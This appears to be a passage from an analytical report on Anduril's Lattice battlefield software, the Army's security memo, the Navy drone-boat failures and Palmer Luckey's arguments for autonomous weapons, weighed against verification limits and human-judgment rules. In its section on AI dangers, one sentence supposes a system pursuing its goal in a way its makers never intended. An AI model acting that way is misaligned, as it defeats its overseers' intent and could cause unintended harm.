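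Independent reporting on the Army's large exercise in California in July 2026 is more mixed. Connection problems temporarily cut some soldiers off from parts of the system, and others kept whiteboard maps as backups while they learned to use their tablets, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). The division's commander, Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, called the system "functional but not optimized" in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026). The Army nevertheless declared it ready for more units, starting with the headquarters of I Corps.

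The Army had already chosen whose data software to use. Lockheed Martin had led a competing prototype with the 25th Infantry Division. In June 2026, after ten months of trials with both divisions, the Army put Anduril in charge of a common data layer for the two, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). This is probably the best evidence in Lattice's favor, because the Army had seen an alternative at work. But the common layer also includes Palantir's Foundry and software from a smaller company, Raft, and Lockheed still runs the overall system for its division.

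### The security memo

On September 5, 2025, early in the prototype's development, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorizing it, wrote in a memo that it was a "very high risk" and that "we cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing." Any authorized user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance, and the system kept no log of what they did. Some outside companies' applications had not gone through an Army security assessment. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 that needed checking, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025).

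Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with the problems. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. Chiulli's superior, Leonel Garciga, said the memo was part of the normal process of finding and fixing flaws. He later said many of the fixes took days or weeks and that he thought only one application still had vulnerabilities, according to The Sunday Guardian.

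Luckey was more combative in Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025), where he said Anduril had simply "turned on all of the features that Lattice already had," and accused the people behind the story of knowing this. If he is right, the missing controls were quick to restore, which fits Garciga's account. But it would also mean that Anduril delivered a prototype for a military network with basic protections switched off. His explanation also doesn't cover the flaws in other companies' applications, which are a drawback of letting so many companies join.

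The Army seems to have taken the warning seriously. By July 2026 every application had to pass code scans and a risk assessment before joining the network, and during testing the system automatically quarantined one that was behaving oddly. Chiulli himself spoke in favor of the Army's next big agreement with Anduril, in March 2026. The failings in the memo look like those of an early prototype, though none of this proves that the network would withstand a determined enemy.

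### The drone boats

The Navy's safety complaint followed a May 2025 launch of 30 uncrewed boats that relied on Lattice. During the launch, boats rejected their instructions and stopped in the water, creating a hazard for other vessels. Crews towed them in overnight, finishing at 9 a.m. In a follow-up report, four sailors accused Anduril of misguiding the military and warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected the software's configuration. These details come from a Wall Street Journal investigation, excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*.

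It isn't clear how many boats stopped. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* put the number at over a dozen. In the reply Chomsky summarized, Anduril said that "several" boats needed a tow because of a software fault, and that it fixed the fault before testing resumed. It argued that large exercises, which combine systems built on different assumptions, are the right place to find such problems. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

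Anduril has a point about testing, and a boat that stops when it gets a bad instruction is safer than one that keeps going at speed. The sailors' charge of being misguided is harder to dismiss, because it concerns what the company told them, and more testing wouldn't fix that. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anduril CEO* that Schimpf explained the run of bad press by saying the established contractors were "gonna fight dirty." That may explain a leak, but it doesn't explain the charge from the four sailors, who weren't competitors.

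### Can the military leave?

In March 2026 the Army merged more than 120 purchases from Anduril into one agreement worth up to $20 billion over ten years. The U.S. Army (2026) described that sum as "the maximum potential value, not an obligated amount," though headlines called it a $20 billion contract. The agreement sets prices and discounts in advance, and the Army then orders what it wants. DefenseScoop's *Army awards Anduril $20B contract with an eye toward counter-drone capabilities* (2026) reports that the first order, for software to coordinate defenses against drones, was worth $87 million, or about 0.4% of the maximum.

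The agreement still makes Anduril the easy choice, and the military may come to depend on it. Defense officials use the term "vendor lock" for when a contractor's system becomes so central that the government can't replace it and has to accept its prices. The Army says the agreement won't replace competition on future programs. Anduril's main answer is that Lattice has open interfaces, so the government can buy sensors, drones and apps from anyone. Palmieri made the same case in 2024, saying "we don't only have to rely on Anduril apps."

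Two examples suggest that this openness is real. More than 60 companies contribute to the Army's new system. According to Anduril's account in Seapower's *Anduril tracks underwater threats at US Navy Lanternfish exercise*, Lattice automatically sent tracks of underwater drones to the Navy's command system during the exercise.

Lattice's interfaces are open, but Anduril sets the terms. Under the April 2025 license for its developer kit, Anduril claims no rights over the apps that others write, but it forbids them to use the kit to build for other platforms. Anduril alone decides what counts as compatible with Lattice, and it may change or withdraw the kit without notice. The Army may be better protected than an app developer because it negotiates its own terms. The Army's contract notice accurately calls Lattice both "proprietary" and "open-architecture."

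Open interfaces make it easy to replace a drone or an app that connects to Lattice. Replacing Lattice itself would get harder as more companies build for it, since each would have to adapt its product. The Army could limit this problem by securing the right to keep using the data formats with another supplier's software, and by occasionally testing whether it can switch. The two competing prototypes gave the Army some leverage, but it gave up part of that leverage when it chose a common data layer.

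## Why does Luckey make autonomy the core of future warfare, and how strong is his case?

In 2018 Anduril's founders talked mostly about surveillance but declined to rule out weapons. Their pitch deck had already included attack drones and autonomous bombers, so they probably held back more from caution about publicity than from doubt about the idea. Luckey had dropped that caution by April 2025, when an interviewer asked him after his TED talk about people who think nobody should build "killer robots" and he replied, "I love killer robots."

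An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Luckey set out most of his case for using AI in weapons in *The AI Arsenal That Could Stop World War III* (2025) and added to it in the 2026 Hoover interview. Some of his arguments support only drones that navigate on their own, which are much less controversial than drones that choose what to attack.

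### Can machines make up for numbers?

Luckey opened his TED talk by imagining a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Missiles destroy air bases and command centers, the United States uses up its precision munitions in eight days, and Taiwan falls within weeks. He then told the story again with autonomous weapons. Allied drones stationed in the region launch within seconds and intercept bombers and cruise missiles. Uncrewed submarines and ships attack from unexpected directions, AI-piloted jets outfight Chinese ones, and the landing fails before any soldier gets ashore.

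Luckey argues that China has a larger navy, army and missile arsenal, and 232 times the shipbuilding capacity, so the United States can keep up only if one person directs many machines. He told the Hoover Institution that the Navy needs about a thousand ships, up from roughly 300, and will never find the sailors for them. He would therefore give most ships small crews, such as 50 people on a destroyer instead of a thousand. American destroyers actually carry about 300 people, but with crews of 50, that many sailors could still run six ships. He would also seal spare ships in argon gas until a war came, an idea he calls the "Twinkie ship."

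China can automate too, which weakens Luckey's case. If machines replace people, the contest shifts to manufacturing, where Luckey himself thinks China is far ahead. He told Hoover that work costing a million dollars in America costs $50,000 to $100,000 in China, and that the Chinese have already automated most of their labor-intensive production. The shipbuilding figure mainly counts merchant ships, so it exaggerates the gap in warships, but yards that build merchant ships could also build drone boats.

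Luckey argues that America is still well ahead in invention and that it has mass-produced weapons before, as when Ford built a B-24 bomber every 63 minutes. But an inventor's lead lasts only until others copy the invention, and Luckey himself complains that American patents are "Chinese instruction manuals." His argument shows that the United States would be foolish to do without autonomy, but not that autonomy would give it the advantage.

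The two Taiwan stories also differ in more than autonomy. In the happier one, the allies have a large stock of weapons near Taiwan that survives the opening missile strikes, which would help whether people or software controlled the weapons. The unhappy one is pessimistic compared with a war game that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research group, published in 2023. China failed to take Taiwan in most of the 24 rounds, though American losses were terrible. The games do support Luckey's worry about munitions, since American forces ran out of long-range anti-ship missiles within about a week.

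At TED, Luckey said the technology "is available today." A year later he told Hoover that the Navy would need about five years to get useful results and ten for "the really interesting things."

### Would it prevent a war?

Luckey says countries go to war only when they disagree about who would win, so a visible ability to win keeps the peace. "Only" is too strong, because a country that expects its rival to grow stronger may attack early even if both sides agree about the odds, as the political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995. A ten-year American plan for a thousand ships could give China a reason to do so.

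Strength is also hard to make visible. In *I Saw the Future of War* (Luckey, 2025), a speech to students in Taiwan, he noted that American planners had expected Ukraine to hold out for three days. Ukraine was much stronger than they thought, but hardly anyone knew it, so its strength didn't deter Russia. Satellite images can show how many ships a country has, but not how good its software is. Anduril also keeps some of its products in a showroom open only to the government.

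Speed is another problem, because if drones launch within seconds of a warning, people have almost no time to notice that the warning was false. Each side also has a reason to shorten its delay, because the slower side may lose its weapons before using them. Luckey generally answers ethical worries by saying that authoritarian governments will build these systems anyway, with fewer scruples. That may be a good reason to build them, but it doesn't help prevent an accidental exchange of fire. Militaries could reduce this risk by letting machines shoot down incoming missiles at full speed while people decide whether to strike back.

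### Jamming and too few pilots

Luckey objects to remote control because a large war would need more pilots than anyone has, and because an enemy who jams the radio link would defeat the whole fleet. He sees no "moral high ground" in giving an opponent such an easy way to win.

Jamming is a strong argument for drones that fly themselves, although it can send those off course too, as Ghost's trouble in Ukraine showed. It is a weaker argument for letting drones choose targets, because a drone could search on its own, send one picture when it found something and wait for a person to approve the attack. If the link was down, it could return, or attack only a target that someone had approved before takeoff. Both sides in Ukraine also use short-range drones that trail a fiber-optic cable, which radio jamming doesn't affect.

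Luckey told the students in Taiwan how a handful of Ukrainian pilots had "remotely" bombed airfields deep inside Russia, using drones that cost a few thousand dollars each. Luckey's example shows what cheap weapons can do in numbers, but not what autonomy adds, because people were flying the drones.

Luckey's point about scale is stronger. Suppose one operator supervises 100 drones, and each finds a possible target every ten minutes. The operator then has six seconds for each decision. Nobody can judge pictures carefully at that rate for hours, so the operator would start approving targets without really checking them. A commander could instead approve a type of target within a certain area and time, but the machine would then make part of the choice. Luckey's argument is therefore strongest for defending against an invasion fleet or a mass missile attack, and weakest for a few drones looking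 for a single truck.

### Do older weapons settle the question?

When journalists tell Luckey not to open Pandora's box by building autonomous weapons, he replies that it was opened long ago. Pit traps and sea mines work without anyone deciding to attack at that moment. Anti-radiation missiles home in on air defense radars. The Navy's Aegis system can fire on targets by itself, and most American warships have guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles and drones.

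He is right that machines have made some of these choices for decades. But a ship's gun fires at fast objects coming straight toward it, usually over open water, and almost nothing civilian behaves like that. A drone looking for soldiers in a town would have to interpret far more ambiguous evidence, over a larger area and for much longer, so the older weapons' safety record is a poor guide to how safe the drone would be.

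The record of automated weapons also includes fatal errors. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for an anti-radiation missile and shot it down, killing both crew members.

Luckey adds that it is too late to stop autonomous weapons. But governments have partly restricted such weapons before, since most countries joined the 1997 treaty that bans antipersonnel landmines. These bans are possible but fragile. The United States never joined the treaty, and several European countries decided in 2025 to leave it because they feared Russia.

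### The school bus and the destroyer

Luckey's most memorable argument is that there is no moral high ground in refusing AI if the result is a mine that can't tell a school bus full of children from Russian armor. This is hard to dispute as a comparison between two mines, but it leaves open how good the smarter mine has to be.

Suppose 1,000 civilian vehicles and 10 armored ones use a mined road. The mines' classifier recognizes 99% of the armored vehicles and mistakes 1% of the civilian ones for armor. The mines would then attack about 10 armored vehicles and 10 civilian ones, so half the vehicles hit would be civilian, even though the maker could truthfully call the mines 99% accurate. Ordinary anti-vehicle mines would be much worse, because they would not distinguish between any of the 1,010 vehicles. But if the smart mines' accuracy led a commander to mine a road he would otherwise have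 left alone, more civilians would die.

A convincing test would therefore measure both error rates in realistic weather and against an opponent using camouflage and decoys. To show with 95% confidence that a classifier misidentifies fewer than one civilian vehicle in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 varied examples of civilian vehicles, all classified correctly. Luckey said at TED that AI "increases precision" and "reduces collateral damage," but gave no figures.

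Luckey told Hoover he would bet his life that his software could tell a Chinese destroyer from a fishing boat, because a destroyer's heat, outline, radio emissions and wake are unmistakable. He may well be right, but this is one of the easiest cases. China also uses fishing boats as a maritime militia, and identifying which ones belong to it is much harder because an image of the hull isn't enough.

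### Is military AI predictable?

In the same interview, Peter Robinson read out a warning by Henry Kissinger, the late secretary of state, that nobody can tell exactly what will happen when AI fighter planes on both sides interact. Luckey said Kissinger was probably thinking of chatbots, which behave randomly and make things up. He said a fighter jet uses very different AI, which engineers can make deterministic and formally verifiable.

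Software is deterministic if the same input, from the same starting state, always produces the same output. That makes faults easier to reproduce and fix, but it doesn't make the output correct. If a drone's deterministic classifier labels a picture of a horse as a person, it will do so every time it gets that picture, and so will every other drone with the same software. Determinism doesn't separate a jet's software from a chatbot either, since much of a chatbot's randomness comes from a setting that engineers can turn off.

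Luckey's answer also covers only one aircraft, while Kissinger was worried about two interacting. In 2011, two Amazon booksellers used simple programs to price the same biology book. One set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Each round of changes raised the prices by about 27%, and the book eventually cost more than $23 million, even though both programs worked as intended. Two air forces would know even less about each other's software than the booksellers did, and would be trying to deceive each other.

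Formal verification means proving mathematically that software meets a written requirement for every input in a given range, instead of testing a sample. It can work for neural networks. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved several properties of networks for an experimental system that keeps aircraft from colliding. One was that the network advises a strong right turn if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. These networks had only five inputs, such as distance and speed, so the researchers could state the requirement exactly.

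An image classifier may have a million inputs, and nobody can define a school bus in terms of pixels, which is why machine learning is used to recognize one. Researchers usually prove something more limited, such as that no change below a certain size to a particular picture will alter its label. Such a proof doesn't show that the label is correct.

Luckey's case is stronger for the ordinary software around the classifier. Engineers could prove that this software never releases a weapon without an approval code, or outside a set zone, provided the drone's sensors report its position correctly. Such a proof would be a valuable safeguard, but it wouldn't establish whether a vehicle inside the zone was a bus.

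Luckey advised the audience to ask the Air Force unit that flies Fury instead of trusting him. The unit's members know how Fury behaves but can't know what a Chinese jet would do.

### Who answers for an attack?

Luckey doesn't want machines to take the blame. He says people should judge each use of AI separately, by whether it is ethical and whether someone takes responsibility for the force used.

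Luckey's principle is close to the Pentagon's policy, Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version says commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It doesn't require a person to approve every shot, but it does require realistic testing, and senior officials must review many new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Luckey's principle needs procedures of this kind, because it is hard to hold anyone responsible if nobody can reconstruct who approved what. The early Army prototype built on Lattice kept no log of what its users did.

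The policy is under pressure from several sources. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complained that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. A Senate panel has approved rules on the subject, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but its approval doesn't make them law.

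Meanwhile, the administration wants to move faster. In June 2026, President Trump told the military to speed up its adoption of AI (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

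The International Committee of the Red Cross wants binding limits instead. Since 2021 it has called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people can't adequately predict, and on any that target people. It would allow others under strict conditions, such as that they attack only military objects, operate for a limited time where there are no civilians, and let a person step in. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, also wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people and keeping the rest under meaningful human control. In 2023 the Red Cross and the UN secretary-general asked governments to agree on a treaty by the end of 2026, but none is in force.

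Luckey and the Red Cross disagree less than his remark about killer robots suggests. Automatic missile defenses, and perhaps a weapon that attacks only destroyers, could meet the Red Cross's conditions. The robotic sentries in his Taiwan story probably couldn't if they fired at soldiers on the beach without a human making the decision.

### Which AI dangers worry him, and who should set the limits?

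Luckey is much more afraid that people might misuse AI than that AI will turn on them. He told Hoover that he fears bioweapons tailored to kill particular ethnic groups or even families, and bacteria that destroy food supplies. He puts a conscious machine that looks after its own interests "way down the list" because he thinks it is a long way off.

The ranking may be reasonable, but it doesn't answer the objections to autonomous weapons. No machine has to be conscious for a mine to blow up a bus, for two air forces to start a war by accident, or for a system to pursue its goal in a way its makers never intended.

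Luckey also thinks AI companies shouldn't decide how the military uses AI. The question became urgent in February 2026, when Hegseth gave Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, an ultimatum in a dispute over AI in weapons and surveillance. The Pentagon then labeled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued, some Google and OpenAI employees backed it, and a judge blocked the label in March, according to Fortune. That month, Fortune quoted Luckey advising Silicon Valley to "stick to a position that this is in the hands of the people."

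The democratic argument for this is good, since nobody elected the head of an AI company. The opposing view is that a company may refuse to sell its product for a use it considers unsafe or wrong, and often knows the product's weaknesses better than the buyer does. Refusing doesn't stop the government from buying elsewhere. Luckey's position would also be stronger if Congress had set the limits, but the main rules are in a Pentagon directive, which the department can rewrite without a vote.

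### Luckey's own interest

Luckey himself acknowledges that he has a financial interest in this argument. "Don't trust me," he told the Hoover audience, because he was making billions of dollars and hoped to make tens of billions from selling weapons. When Robinson asked whether a $1.5 trillion defense budget was too large, Luckey said he couldn't call it too much money, or he might get less of it. His candor is welcome, but his case still needs evidence from someone who isn't selling the weapons.

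His interest matters more now that he has an official role. On September 30, 2026, Hegseth named Luckey, Elon Musk and Newt Gingrich, the former House speaker, to lead Project Meridian, a Pentagon study of future warfare. Demarest (2026) noted in *Musk returns to Trump world for Pentagon war study* that Luckey's and Musk's companies both have large Pentagon contracts. According to Stanciuc (2026) in *Project Meridian*, the three co-directors' findings are due by January 28, 2027, in a public report with a classified annex. The study's subjects include AI and autonomy, so Luckey will help recommend the kinds of weapons that Anduril makes.

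Days later the Navy gave Anduril a submarine manufacturing deal worth up to $2.9 billion, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Anduril nets $2.9 billion US Navy submarine shipyard contract*. Deals of that size usually take months to arrange, so the timing alone is poor evidence of favoritism.

Three watchdog groups sued on November 2, arguing in POGO's *Complaint* (2026) that Meridian is a federal advisory committee and must by law have a charter, open its meetings and balance its membership. They said it had already met in private at least twice and had no member who would represent concerns about the risks of relying on AI in war. According to The Dispute Index's *Project Meridian lawsuit* (2026), the Pentagon says that MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government, applies safeguards against conflicts of interest. Those safeguards might keep Luckey from steering a contract to Anduril,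 but they wouldn't add anyone to the panel who doubts his case for autonomy.
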